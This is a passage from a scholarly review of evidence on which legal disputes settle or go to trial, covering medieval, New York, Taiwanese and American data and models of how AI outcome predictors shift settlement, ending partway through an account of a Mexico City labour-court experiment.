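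In *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* (2012), Klerman compares 240 such cases from 1239 to 1263. Combining the two periods for which the article gives detailed figures produces this table:

| How the prosecution ended | Cases | Guilty as charged | Guilty of something less | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides settled | 60 | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| The prosecutor went to trial | 123 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
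| The prosecutor gave up | 57 | 21% | 5% | 74% |

So juries convicted on the full charge more than twice as often in the settled cases. Klerman and Lee's 2025 review reverses these figures, giving 82% for litigated cases and 37% for settled ones. This must be a mistake, because the original article reports the higher figure for settled cases throughout, and the review later cites the study for its low win rate at trial.

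The difference already existed between 1239 and 1249, when juries found 87% of settling defendants guilty as charged, compared with 44% of those whose prosecutors went to trial. Those early years matter because the new policy probably still took people by surprise. People who expect a trial even if they settle have less reason to settle, or may settle different cases.

Klerman expected the pattern because defendants had more at stake than prosecutors. A convicted defendant usually paid a heavy fine to the king, while the prosecutor gained little beyond satisfaction and avoiding a small fine for false prosecution. Defendants therefore had good reason to buy off any prosecutor with a strong case. But most defendants also knew whether they were guilty, so private information explains the pattern equally well. Verdicts of partial guilt, which lie between conviction on the full charge and acquittal,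 were almost four times as common at trial as after settlement, which is some evidence that close cases were also more likely to be tried.

Many records omit the verdict or don't make clear whether the prosecutor settled or simply gave up. If those cases were very unlike the ones with full records, they could eliminate the difference, though Klerman considers this implausible. Jurors may also have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt, which would inflate the 82%. Two thirds of the prosecutions that weren't dropped also went to trial, far more than the model allows if trials cost more than settlements. Klerman answers that settling may have been more expensive, because judges fined those who settled and few people had lawyers.

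The bottom row of the table matters for anyone who measures accuracy. It shows that 52% of the cases without a contested trial ended in a verdict of guilty as charged. The settled cases were mostly strong and the dropped ones mostly weak, so this average combines two groups that differ from the tried cases in opposite directions.

### Settlement amounts in New York

Modern courts don't give verdicts in settled cases, but researchers can see what settlements were worth in Manhattan and the Bronx. Lawyers there who work for a share of the proceeds must file a confidential "closing statement" when a case ends, even if the client got nothing. For *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (2017), Helland, Klerman and colleagues obtained a court order to study the statements from 2004 to 2013. Of 292,689 cases, 84% settled, clients abandoned 13%, and only 1.3% ended in a judgment or other ruling.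 Almost half of all the cases ended before anyone filed a lawsuit.

Plaintiffs won 29% of the decided cases and received an average of $315,187 when they won. The average across all decided cases, counting losses as zero, was $92,534. The average settlement was slightly less, at $89,168. If strong claims had settled and weak ones had gone to court, as in the malpractice study, settlements should have been worth noticeably more than judgments.

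Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) suggest from this that selection effects "may be small or nonexistent" (*Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*). They built their model without selection to fit the data, but they also show that generalised versions of the screening, signalling and Priest-Klein models fit the same data. For example, defendants might know more in some cases and plaintiffs in others, and the two distortions could cancel out on average.

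A more basic reason for caution is that the comparison is in dollars. A claim with a 90% chance of winning $100,000 is worth $90,000 on average, and a claim with a 29% chance of winning $315,000 is worth roughly the same. If the first kind settled and the second kind went to court, the averages would match even though selection had removed nearly all the likely winners. The New York data are good evidence that decided cases are not worth much more or less than settled ones, but they provide little evidence of whether plaintiffs would have won the settled cases, which is what most outcome predictors forecast.

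The match in the averages also depends on leaving out the abandoned cases. If these count as zero, the average case that ended without a ruling brought in about $77,000 instead of $89,000. The distributions are similar too, but the cases that reached a ruling include more very small and very large claims. To compare the distributions, Helland and colleagues multiply each award by plaintiffs' overall chance of winning. With the 2017 figures, the median award of $30,000 becomes about $8,800, below the median settlement of $12,000. At the 90th percentile, adjusted awards are higher than settlements, at about $194,000 compared with $125,000.

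In other courts, there is clearer evidence that the amount at stake affects which cases go to trial. Leandra Lederman (1999) found that American tax cases were more likely to go to trial when more money was at stake, as the Priest-Klein trial condition predicts if costs rise more slowly than the amount at stake.

### Win rates where more cases settle

Researchers who can't see the details of settlements can still test the limit hypothesis by comparing groups of cases across courts. If the hypothesis is right, the plaintiff win rate should be closer to 50% in groups where trials are rarer. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel 1993, published in a journal in 1995) tested this prediction and is still among the most careful tests.

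Waldfogel grouped American federal cases by judge and by type of case. In groups where only about a tenth of cases went to trial, plaintiffs won close to half of the trials. In groups where trials were common, win rates varied widely, and some were close to zero or 100%. In a 1998 follow-up study, Waldfogel compared early and late stages of litigation and found that win rates moved towards 50% as cases progressed.

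The simple models with one informed side predict the opposite. As trials become rarer, only the informed parties with the strongest cases should still go to court, and they should win nearly every time. Waldfogel concluded that the federal data fit Priest and Klein better. The contrast assumes, as Chang and Hubbard explain, that disputes range from hopeless to certain to succeed. If the informed side never had better than an even chance of winning, its win rate would approach 50% in these models too.

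Theodore Eisenberg had come to a less favourable conclusion in 1990, also using federal data. If plaintiffs everywhere had a 50% chance at trial, win rates in different districts and types of case would vary only as much as runs of coin tosses do. They varied more, so Eisenberg rejected the 50% rate. His result is compatible with Waldfogel's finding that win rates came closer to 50% where fewer cases were tried.

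Taiwan offers a harder test because its courts differ so much from the ones Priest and Klein had in mind. Few litigants have lawyers. Litigants have to disclose the evidence they plan to use in court, but the requirements are much more limited than in American discovery. Private information should therefore last longer, which should favour the screening and signalling models. Chang and Hubbard analysed 476,709 Taiwanese civil cases that ended between 2010 and 2015. Only 24% settled, even counting every withdrawal as a settlement. Plaintiffs won all or part of their claim in about 85% of the rest.

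Chang and Hubbard divided the cases by type, region, procedure, level of court and year, and found that groups with higher settlement rates had win rates slightly closer to 50%. A group with a settlement rate 10 percentage points higher had a win rate 2.2 points closer to 50%. Without debt-collection cases, the figure fell to about 1.2 points. For cases worth more than $75,000, there was no detectable relationship.

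The drop from 2.2 to 1.2 points suggests another explanation for part of the pattern. About 70% of Taiwanese cases over borrowed money end in a default judgment, and 95% end entirely in the plaintiff's favour. Borrowers often don't respond, so these cases seldom settle and plaintiffs usually win unopposed. A group with many such cases will have a low settlement rate and a win rate far from 50%, whether or not anyone estimated the merits accurately. The same may be true of some of the American groups in which trials were common.

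Chang and Hubbard also tried to test the effect of private information directly. They assumed that it matters more in accident claims, where only the defendant knows how much care they took, than in contract disputes. As expected, win rates were further from 50% in accident claims than in contract disputes. But the result reversed when they counted a partial win as half a win, so it doesn't support either side.

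The evidence from Taiwan is stronger on the condition for trial. Most lawyers there charge a flat fee, so within each type of procedure, a larger claim costs little more to litigate. Settling a larger claim therefore saves a smaller share of the damages, and the model predicts that larger claims will go to trial more often. Settlement rates did fall steadily as claims got larger.

Larger claims also had win rates closer to 50%, even though fewer of them settled, which appears to conflict with the theory. Chang and Hubbard adopt Klerman's explanation that suing over a small sum makes sense only if you are nearly sure to win, while a large sum can justify suing even when the outcome is uncertain. The selection would then have happened before filing rather than at settlement. This explanation is plausible for the lower courts, but appeals should show the same pattern and did not.

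Wei Cui and Zhiyuan Wang (2017) studied Chinese lawsuits against government agencies, which plaintiffs usually lose. Plaintiffs' win rates were higher, and so closer to 50%, in groups of cases where courts decided a smaller share.

### Forecasts as a measuring instrument

Two studies from 2026 use AI to estimate how uncertain the outcome of each case is, which earlier researchers could only infer. If the forecasts are well calibrated, a researcher can tell a set of close cases from a mix of sure winners and sure losers, even when both have the same win rate.

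Stiglitz, of Cornell University, fine-tuned a language model on fifteen years of filings, oral arguments and decisions from the US Supreme Court, then tested it on 56 cases from the term that began in October 2024. The model predicted 82% of the outcomes correctly, and a crowd of human forecasters got 76%. Always predicting reversal would have been right 73% of the time, because the justices reverse the lower court in most of the cases they hear. The model beat that baseline by only five cases, 46 to 41.

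The model gave reversal an average probability of about 65%. Most forecasts were in the middle of the range, and very few cases looked like a certain loss for either side. Stiglitz concludes that the results largely support Priest and Klein. On this view, the average is above 50% because the justices choose their own cases and tend to choose decisions they think are wrong.

But a forecast near the middle can mean either that the case is close or that the model has little information about it. A model based only on the reversal rate would give every case a 73% chance of reversal. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but would include no sure losers, whatever the cases were really like. The results show some sign of this problem. Every forecast made with at least 75% confidence was correct, which suggests that the forecasts were too cautious and that more of the cases were near-certain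 than they appeared.

Another problem is that the forecasts are meant to measure the parties' uncertainty when they decided to continue to the Supreme Court, but they rely heavily on the oral argument, which takes place long after that decision. When Stiglitz retrained the model without the oral argument transcripts, its accuracy fell to 71%, slightly below that of always predicting reversal.

All 56 cases were decided, which matters most for the trial selection hypothesis because showing that they are uncertain doesn't show that they are more uncertain than the cases that stopped earlier. Stiglitz proposes a better test, which is to build a model from information available in every appeal and compare its forecasts for cases that reached the Supreme Court with its forecasts for cases that didn't.

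Lera and colleagues can make a comparison of this kind, because their 102,721 civil cases include settlements. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of each forecast:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

The three probabilities are for a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement. Entropy is zero if one outcome is certain, and about 1.10 if all three are equally likely. A forecast of 90%, 5% and 5% has an entropy of about 0.39.

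Cases that are harder to predict last longer. Average entropy rises from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to about 0.88 for the latest, but among cases of the same length, it hardly changes as the case goes on. The average rises because the cases that will last longest are already harder to predict when they begin, and the easier ones drop out along the way. Lera and colleagues see this as a version of Priest and Klein's selection that operates at every stage of a lawsuit instead of only at the choice between settlement and trial.

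The headline accuracy of 61% is a share of documents, not of cases, so a lawsuit with ten documents counts ten times. Since long cases are harder to predict, the average accuracy per case is probably higher than 61%.

The settlement results fit the theory less well. About a quarter of the most predictable documents came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to middling uncertainty, then fell to about a third for the most uncertain documents. Priest and Klein would expect the fall at the uncertain end, where the two sides are most likely to disagree, but they would also expect the most settlements at the predictable end, where there is little to disagree about. Bargaining models assume that both sides take part, but Lera and colleagues suggest that many of these clear cases end in default or dismissal because one side never contests them, as with the Taiwanese borrowers.

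Part of the pattern is mechanical, as Lera and colleagues acknowledge. The model's most confident forecasts are usually of a win or a loss, so few of those cases should settle if the forecasts are accurate. The least confident forecasts give each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, so about a third of those cases should settle, and about a third did. Entropy also mixes uncertainty about the merits with uncertainty about whether the parties will settle. If a plaintiff would certainly win in court but is as likely to settle as not, the forecast is split evenly between a win and a settlement, and the case looks uncertain even though its merits are clear. Lera and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a measure that covers only wins and losses.

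Their records also count a settlement as a loss for the plaintiff when the docket shows only a dismissal. If such settlements are common in clear cases, misclassification partly explains the low settlement rate among predictable cases. The sample leaves out disputes that ended before filing, which made up almost half of the New York cases.

Even so, forecasts like these provide information that win rates cannot. Waldfogel inferred from trials that outcomes were more uncertain in tort cases than in contract or property cases, while Lera and colleagues find tort cases the most predictable. These results need not conflict, because Waldfogel estimated the parties' uncertainty in cases that reached trial, while the 2026 figure measures what a model can't predict from the public record across all filed cases. If both are right, the tort cases that reach trial are particularly unrepresentative of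 those filed.

### The evidence on each hypothesis

The trial selection hypothesis has the best support. The malpractice and medieval studies compare settled and tried cases directly and find large differences. The New York study finds similar values but doesn't establish that the merits were similar. But in both studies that found a difference, the tried cases were weaker than the settled ones, not just closer. That favours explanations based on unequal stakes or private information over the simplest form of Priest and Klein's model.

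The evidence for the fifty-percent limit hypothesis is indirect and modest. In American, Taiwanese and Chinese data, win rates tend to be nearer 50% where fewer cases are tried, but uncontested claims may account for some of this. A laboratory experiment by Linda Stanley and Don Coursey (1990) separately supports the mechanism behind the hypothesis. People who bargained over simulated lawsuits settled more often when they had more precise estimates of the verdict. An experiment in Mexico City's courts has since examined whether real litigants respond the same way.

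The fifty-percent bias hypothesis has hardly had a fair test. It compares the win rate across all disputes with the win rate at trial, and the medieval records are one of the few sources from which both can be calculated. The result depends on what counts as a win. Leaving out the dropped cases, juries found 52% of all defendants guilty as charged but only 37% of those whose prosecutors went to trial, so selection moved the rate away from 50%. If partial guilt also counts as a win for the prosecutor, the rates are 75% and 67%, and selection moved the rate towards 50%. Even these records aren't a fair test, because the hypothesis requires equal stakes, which these prosecutors and defendants didn't have.

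There is little direct evidence that unequal stakes lower plaintiffs' win rates, although they are a popular explanation. Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller (1996) compared many types of case and found that plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8 percent lower when defendants had more at stake, a result that was only borderline significant. Several other factors they tested, including private information and disputes about damages instead of liability, did more to explain departures from 50%. Waldfogel estimated that plaintiffs have more at stake in contract and property cases, and that defendants have more at stake in tort cases. But those estimates come from fitting the Priest-Klein model to trial and win rates, so they aren't independent evidence that the model is right about stakes.

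The no inferences hypothesis looks false. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue (1995) reasoned that workers who lose their jobs in a recession have more trouble finding new ones, and are therefore more likely to sue over discrimination even with a weak case. If selection were as strong as Priest and Klein believed, the extra weak claims would settle and the win rate at trial would stay the same, but it fell. This test assumes that recessions change which workers sue and not how courts treat them. However, many other studies have found that outcomes vary with the judge's race, gender or appointing president, which also shouldn't happen if selection hid every difference. A change in who sues can therefore affect the results at trial, though selection weakens the effect.

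## How outcome predictors change which disputes settle

In the Priest-Klein model, a case goes to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win is higher than the defendant's estimate by more than K, the extra cost of a trial as a share of the damages. An outcome predictor changes those estimates, and its effect on settlement depends on who sees the forecast. In the earlier example of the accident on the 30 mph road, each side's own estimate of the driver's speed has a standard error (σ) of 5 mph. This time the damages are $100,000 and the two sides would together save $30,000 by settling, so K is 30 percentage points.

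### Each side has its own forecast

Suppose the victim and the driver buy different predictors, each with a standard error of 5 mph that is unrelated to any other error in the case. Each side averages the forecast with its own estimate, which cuts its error to about 3.5 mph. The two sides' estimates now tend to be closer together. But each side is surer of its own estimate, so a 1 mph gap between the estimates makes a bigger difference to the probabilities each side assigns to the outcome. These effects cancel out when the car was going exactly 30 mph, the standard, and the dispute has a 24% chance of going to trial, the same as before anyone bought a predictor.

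Forecasts make trials rarer in disputes further from the standard. A car doing 35 mph was one σ above the limit before the forecasts and 1.4 σ above it afterwards, so the chance of a trial falls from 17% to 12%. This process underlies the fifty-percent limit hypothesis.

Gelbach showed that the win rate approaches 50% only if errors fall evenly in both directions. The two predictors must also make different mistakes, but rival vendors' tools trained on the same court records will often be wrong about the same cases.

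### Both sides see the same forecast

Let the shared forecast be f, the true speed plus an error with standard deviation τ. Commercial tools give a probability instead of a speed, but here the two are interchangeable. A forecast of 30 mph means a 50% chance for the victim, and any other forecast means a chance of Φ((f − y∗)/τ). Each side combines f with its own estimate and weights each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard error. The victim's combined estimate is:

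m_p = (τ²y_p + σ²f)/(σ² + τ²)

The driver's combined estimate, m_d, has y_d in place of y_p. Subtracting one from the other removes the forecast:

m_p − m_d = τ²(y_p − y_d)/(σ² + τ²)

Each combined estimate has a standard error of s = στ/√(σ² + τ²). The probabilities depend on distances measured in units of this error, so the last step is to divide by s:

(m_p − m_d)/s = [τ/√(σ² + τ²)] × (y_p − y_d)/σ

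The disagreement, measured in standard deviations, shrinks by a factor of τ/√(σ² + τ²), which is always less than 1. Private forecasts do not shrink it in this way.

If τ equals σ, the factor is 0.71. Suppose the victim estimates 30 mph, which is exactly the standard, and the driver estimates 25. Without a forecast, the victim puts the victim's chance of winning at 50% and the driver puts it at 16%. The 34-point gap is larger than K, so they go to trial. If both then see a forecast of 30 mph, the victim's combined estimate stays at 30 and the driver's rises to 27.5. They now put the victim's chance at 50% and 24%, and the 26-point gap is smaller than K, so the case settles.

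This derivation assumes that neither side has prior beliefs about how common strong and weak cases are, so both start by treating every speed as equally likely. Klerman and colleagues start from the same simplification in their bargaining model, and find that as the parties' errors shrink, the win rate under other distributions approaches the win rate under this one. The derivation also assumes that the errors of the victim, the driver and the predictor are independent. If all three relied on the same mistaken witness, both sides would count that witness more than once and become too confident.

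The two sides' estimates would still move closer together if the forecast f were wrong, because f drops out of the difference between them. How much closer they move depends on the weight both sides give the forecast, so a poor predictor will prevent as many disagreements as a good one if both sides trust it as much.

The main consequence concerns which cases are left. Suppose both sides trust a predictor with a standard error of 2.5 mph, half their own. They then give it 80% of the weight. The model produces approximately these chances of a trial:

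| True speed | Forecast | Chance of a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | None | 24% |
| 35 mph | None | 17% |
| 30 mph | 30 mph (50% for the victim) | 10% |
| 35 mph | 30 mph (50%) | 8% |
| 30 mph | 35 mph (98%) | 0.1% |
| 35 mph | 35 mph (98%) | Under 0.1% |

When the forecast is 50%, the car's true speed makes little difference to the chance of a trial. Almost no cases go to trial when the forecast is 98%, even if the car was exactly at the limit, making the case as close as possible. As both sides rely more on one tool, the cases that still go to trial are increasingly those it puts near 50%, whether or not they are truly close. Priest and Klein described selection by closeness to the decision standard. A shared predictor that both sides trust replaces much of that with selection by the predictor's output, including its mistakes.

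### Only one side has the forecast

Now suppose only the driver has a predictor, and it reveals the car's true speed. If the car was doing 35 mph, the driver knows the victim would win. The victim can't be more optimistic than that, so the case settles. If the car was doing 25 mph, the driver knows the victim would lose, and refuses to settle whenever the victim sees more than a 30% chance of winning. That happens 32% of the time, compared with a 17% chance of a trial without the predictor.

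If every speed is equally common, the total number of trials hardly changes, but the share that victims win falls from half to none. The shift would be smaller with real predictors, which are far from perfect. It would also be smaller if victims took a refusal to settle as a sign that they would lose, which this version of the model doesn't allow.

*Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism* (Engstrom and Gelbach, 2020) reaches a similar result from Bebchuk's screening model. The surgeon's figures can illustrate the argument. A hospital faces many claims of $100,000, and a trial costs each side $10,000. The hospital can't tell the claims apart and gives each patient a 50% chance of winning, so it expects a trial to cost it $60,000 on average. Patients demand $60,000, and the hospital always pays. Then it buys a predictor that separates the claims into two equal groups,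 one with an 80% chance of winning and the other with 20%. The hospital still pays the first group but refuses to pay the second, because those trials cost it only $30,000 on average. Half of the claims now go to trial, where patients win 20% of the time.

The hospital's average cost falls from $60,000 to $45,000, and the entire loss falls on patients with weak claims, who used to receive settlements because other patients had strong ones. Engstrom and Gelbach assume that patients keep making the same demands. If patients learned about the predictor, they would do better to demand $90,000, which the hospital would pay to those with strong claims. The hospital's average cost would then return to $60,000, so the predictor benefits the hospital only while patients fail to adjust. Patients would receive an average of $50,000, and the other $10,000 would be spent on trials that were unnecessary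 before.

Engstrom and Gelbach think that when only one side uses a predictor, it generally helps that side and harms the other, though they call this view contestable. They are concerned about who will have the tools. Settlement amounts are mostly confidential, so a company that defends thousands of similar claims has data that a person suing once can't get.

*Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom, 2023) describes software that Walmart developed with a law firm and a technology company for employment disputes and slip-and-fall claims. The software reportedly predicts a case's outcome and the cost of litigating it from details such as who the plaintiff's lawyer is. A company with such a tool can settle strong claims early and fight weak ones. Engstrom calls this the "litigation of losers" and expects it to push precedents and damages in defendants' favour, because later courts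 and negotiators look to decided cases.

Colossus, the other main example in Engstrom's chapter, points to a different outcome. Most large American property and casualty insurers have used this program to value injury claims. The consultants McKinsey found that the insurer Allstate paid around 20% less on claims that went through it. Lawyers for the injured mostly accepted the lower offers instead of going to trial. The median jury award in a car accident case was $17,000 in 2005, which would bring a lawyer about $5,500. For claims of that size, a plaintiff who gets a low offer will usually take it or give up. One-sided prediction should therefore add losing cases to the trial record mainly where the damages are large enough to make a 20% chance of winning worth pursuing.

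### What silence reveals

An informed defendant could also show the plaintiff the forecast. A surgeon with an 80% chance of winning can offer the patient $20,000, and both do better than at trial if the patient believes the forecast. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models this possibility in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (2024). He assumes a perfect predictor whose reports nobody can fake, and asks who would pay for one.

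Suppose a patient claims $100,000, and a trial would cost the patient $5,000 and the surgeon $35,000. Both think the patient has a 50% chance of winning. They split the savings from avoiding a trial equally, so they settle for $65,000. If the surgeon buys the forecast and it predicts a win for the surgeon, the surgeon discloses it and the patient drops the claim. If it predicts a win for the patient, the surgeon says nothing. But the patient knows that the surgeon bought the forecast and would have disclosed a favorable one, so the patient infers that it was unfavorable. They settle for $115,000, the damages plus half the difference in trial costs.

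On average the surgeon would pay $57,500 instead of $65,000, so the forecast is worth up to $7,500 to the surgeon. But nobody buys it, because the two sides can settle beforehand and share what it would have cost. If the forecast costs $5,000, they settle for $60,000, which is $5,000 less than if the predictor weren't available. A researcher who looked for the predictor's effects only in cases where someone used it would miss this change. Gans suggests that the parties' ability to settle without buying a forecast is one reason vendors sell subscriptions instead of charging by the case.

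The result changes if the two sides start from different beliefs. Suppose the patient is convinced of a 60% chance of winning, while the surgeon is convinced the patient's chance is 10%. That 50-point gap is worth $50,000, more than the $40,000 they would spend on a trial, so without a forecast they go to court. Talking wouldn't necessarily help. Lee and Klerman explain, drawing on a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann, that people who start from different beliefs can go on disagreeing even when each knows the other's estimate and both know that they know, whereas people who start from the same beliefs can't. In Gans's model, the surgeon would pay up to $33,500 for a forecast and the patient up to $14,000. At a price between those figures, only the surgeon buys it, and the case settles whatever it predicts.

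Having only one side buy a forecast thus prevents trials in Gans's model but causes them in Engstrom and Gelbach's. The results differ because the other side knows different things in each model. Engstrom and Gelbach note that a plaintiff may be unable to tell whether a silent defendant has an unfavourable forecast or none at all. Suppose only half of surgeons buy a forecast. A patient who starts with a 50% chance of winning and hears nothing should raise that estimate to 67%, not 100%, because most silent surgeons have no forecast. This ambiguity is likely to be common with subscriptions, because they leave no purchase to observe in a particular case.

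Gans also compares the American rule, under which each side pays its own costs, with the English rule, under which the loser pays both sides' costs. Which rule makes a forecast more valuable depends on whether the case would have settled without it.

*Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* models two optimistic parties who expect that public information about their case may arrive before the trial. If it arrives, they settle at once. Unless it arrives, they may settle immediately, hold out until a deadline or never agree, depending on how optimistic they are. Expecting a forecast next month can therefore lead both sides to delay a settlement they would otherwise have reached today.

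When only one side uses an outcome predictor, a court could order it to share the predictions with its opponent. In the United States, the work product doctrine normally lets lawyers keep their case preparations from the other side. Engstrom and Gelbach argue that the doctrine may not fully cover software that needs little of a lawyer's judgement, such as a tool that reads the filings and returns a probability. They expect litigants to start asking for the other side's software estimates of what a case is worth.

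### Will the forecasts be good enough?

All of these models assume that the forecasts contain useful information, which Engstrom and Gelbach doubted in 2020. Their first reason was the cost of data. The US federal courts charge for documents, and buying three from each of 20,000 cases would have cost about $90,000. An estimate for the whole archive was around $1 billion. Vendors such as Pre/Dicta, which has data on millions of past cases, have since overcome this obstacle, at least partly.

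The other doubts are about how people respond to predictions, so more data won't remove them. If a predictor identifies a court as fast, plaintiffs will file there and slow it down. Engstrom and Gelbach also imagine two courts of about equal size, one of which dismisses 60% of injury claims while the other dismisses 20%. Defendants who learn this will assume the judges explain the difference and try to move every case to the first court. But if the second court's claims were stronger, and would fail 20% of the time anywhere, the first court's dismissal rate will drop to 40% once it hears them all.

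Transferring a case to a new court can change settlements even if the forecast behind the transfer was wrong. If both sides believe the defendant will win in the new court, the case is likely to settle soon after the transfer, on poor terms for the plaintiff. The court then never issues the ruling that would have shown the forecast was wrong.

Engstrom and Gelbach accept that litigants' behaviour could eventually stabilise, and that forecasts might then be right because people act on them. Their doubts are strongest about the choice of court. As the shared forecast showed, a predictor can affect settlements even if it is wrong, as long as both sides believe it.

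### Which disputes become lawsuits

Predictors also affect which claims lawyers accept, before there is a lawsuit to settle. Suppose a lawyer would receive $30,000 if a claim succeeds and must put in $12,000 of work either way. The claim is worth taking if its chance of success is above 40%. Without a predictor, the lawyer accepts every client in a group that looks similar and has an average chance of 45%. If a predictor shows that half of them have a 60% chance and half have 30%, the lawyer turns away the second half.

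But the same predictor can also add claims. If the group's average chance were 35%, the lawyer would refuse everyone without a forecast. With a forecast that separates the clients into halves with 50% and 20% chances, the lawyer would accept the stronger half. Better screening therefore reduces filings in fields where lawyers already take most clients, and increases them in fields that lawyers avoid. In both kinds of field, the claims lawyers file are stronger on average than the disputes people bring them, as long as the forecasts are sound.

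*Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* (Alexander, 2023) describes how some employment lawyers, without prediction software, moved from discrimination cases to unpaid-wage cases, which were easier to prove. People with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer. One of the first to specialise in wage claims was Gregg Shavitz, a Florida injury lawyer who had discovered by accident that clients were owed overtime. A predictor might find neglected claims like these overtime claims more systematically. It might also let a firm fill most of its caseload with near-certain winners and use the income to take a few risky cases.

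Outcome predictors are most likely to harm unusual claims. Alexander's example is a 2005 case in which Emily B. sought child support from Elisa B., her former partner, for twins born during their relationship. The statute referred to a "mother" and a "father". The California Supreme Court reasoned by analogy from earlier cases, some involving parents with no biological tie to the child, and ordered Elisa to pay. Alexander doubts that a predictor would have predicted this. AI models have become much better at legal analogy since 2023, which weakens that part of the argument. The larger problem is that new claims really are risky. A well-calibrated predictor might correctly give one a 15% chance of winning, and a lawyer who works for a share of the award would be right to decline it, even though a win would help thousands of other people.

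Cheap forecasts can also reach people who never see a lawyer. In a 2017 study by the largest American funder of civil legal aid, 71% of low-income households had a civil legal problem in the past year, and 86% of those problems got inadequate help or none. If even a small share of these people used a predictor and then sued on their own, courts would see many claims of a kind they rarely see now. Alexander treats the net effect on filing as an open empirical question.

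Defendants' predictors also affect filing. The hospital's patients with a 20% chance of winning could settle for $60,000 because the hospital couldn't identify them. Once it can, a weak claim is worth only $10,000 after trial costs, so fewer patients will file. The extra trials in Engstrom and Gelbach's model may therefore last only until patients and their lawyers learn that weak claims no longer settle.

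### When trials could rise

A forecast can widen the disagreement between two sides if only one believes it. In the earlier example, the victim estimates the speed at 30 mph and the driver estimates 25. If a predictor with a 5 mph error estimates 40, a victim who trusts it will put the victim's chance of winning at 92%, while a driver who dismisses it will still put it at 16%. The gap between them grows from 34 percentage points to 76. This may be common, since people more readily trust a forecast that favours them.

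Even a forecast that both sides trust can cause a trial by casting doubt on a case that seemed clear. If the victim estimates the driver's speed at 40 mph and the driver estimates 33, they put the victim's chances of winning at 98% and 73%, and they settle. A forecast of 25 mph moves both estimates towards the speed limit and lowers those chances to 76% and 39%. The gap grows from 25 points to 37, so they go to trial.

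Cheaper litigation works in the same direction, because it lowers K. Engstrom cites an estimate from 2000 that the search for relevant documents accounted for a third to a half of total costs in cases where the parties pursued it actively. Software now does much of that work. In the case that settled because of a shared forecast, the gap was 26 points. If AI also made litigation cheaper, so that settling saved the two sides $20,000 instead of $30,000, K would fall to 20 points and the case would go to trial.

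Finally, the number of trials can rise even as the share of disputes that reach trial falls. If 4% of 1,000 claims go to trial, a court holds 40 trials. If predictors cut the share to 3% but cheap advice raises the number of claims to 1,800, it holds 54. Many of those plaintiffs would not have sued before, so the court's decided cases would include kinds of dispute that were rare in the predictor's training data.

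## Evidence from litigants who were shown predictions

In theory, a forecast can prevent a trial or cause one, depending on who sees it and who believes it. Researchers tested the effect in real lawsuits by giving forecasts to randomly chosen litigants at Mexico City's labour court. *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2024) reports that the forecasts nearly doubled settlement rates, but worked only when the plaintiff was there to receive them. An earlier working paper with the same title (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018, revised 2020) breaks down how the lawsuits eventually ended.

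### Overconfident litigants in a slow court

Nearly all the court's cases come from workers who say their employer dismissed them without the severance pay the law requires, which is at least 90 days' wages. At the time of the experiment, the court received more than 35,000 cases a year and resolved fewer than 30,000. The law allows about three months for a case, but cases that reached a ruling took 2.4 years on average, even excluding those still open. More than half of the workers who won a ruling collected nothing, because firms went bankrupt, moved their assets or paid bribes.

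A typical plaintiff earned $500 to $700 a month and had been in the job for about 18 months, Joyce Sadka said in *Bargaining through Agents* (2025), a podcast from CSAE, an Oxford research centre. More than 80% of plaintiffs were using the court for the first time. Only 27% knew how many days' pay the law guaranteed them, and about half didn't know what their own lawsuit asked for.

Before hearings in 2016, the researchers asked each side how likely it was to win. Workers put their chances at 79% on average, and employers' lawyers put theirs at 68%. These add up to 147%, so at least one side was overconfident. The researchers' outcome predictor, which they called the calculator, estimated the workers' average chance at 41%.

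The employers' lawyers in effect gave the worker a 32% chance, 47 points below the worker's own figure. In the Priest-Klein model, a case with a gap that wide goes to trial unless settling would save the two sides a combined amount equal to almost half of the damages. The gap was smaller in a second group of cases, where workers put their chances at 80%, employers' lawyers put them at 60%, and the calculator's average was 33%. If the calculator was roughly right, both sides overrated the worker's case, and their errors did not balance out as the fifty-percent limit hypothesis requires.

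### How the researchers built the calculator

The court has 20 subcourts, each handling different industries. The first version of the calculator used 2,158 lawsuits that workers filed in one subcourt in 2011 or 2012 and that ended by December 2015. Judges had ruled in only 55 of them, so the researchers added 241 rulings from slightly older cases to estimate what happens at trial. The second version used 5,005 concluded cases from five subcourts.

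The inputs came from the worker's initial filing and included the daily wage, weekly hours, time in the job, type of lawyer and specific claims. The researchers trained several kinds of model on 70% of the cases. For each outcome, they kept the model whose predictions correlated best with the actual results in the other 30%, which does not test calibration.

When the researchers built the calculator, 29% of the cases from 2011 and 2012 were still open. Settlements in this court almost always come within two years of filing, so most of the open cases were going to end with a ruling, or with the worker dropping the case or letting it expire. A predictor trained only on concluded cases could therefore be biased. To check, Sadka and colleagues drew 956 unfinished cases from 2011 and compared their recorded characteristics with those of the finished ones. They also compared the training cases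 with the cases in the experiment. The groups matched closely in both comparisons, except that workers in the experiment more often asked for their jobs back, which tends to make cases longer.

The open and concluded cases looked alike on paper but evidently ended differently. Among the 5,005 concluded cases, 63% settled and about 9% ended in a ruling. Sadka and colleagues estimate that, once the open cases are included, 55% of lawsuits settle and 25% end in a ruling. Rulings were thus roughly a third as common in the training data as in that estimate. Litigants were told about this possible bias when they received their forecasts. The researchers argue that it didn't affect the forecast they considered most important, the average payment in a settlement, because so few of the open cases were going to settle. That seems right, but the forecasts of how a case would end are more doubtful.

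### Three rounds of random assignment

The experiment had three phases. The last two columns show how many cases settled without the calculator and how many percentage points it added.

| Phase | Who took part | Cases | Settled without it | Added by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: March to May 2016 | Parties at hearings at any stage, in one subcourt | 636 | 6.2% the same day | 5.2 points |
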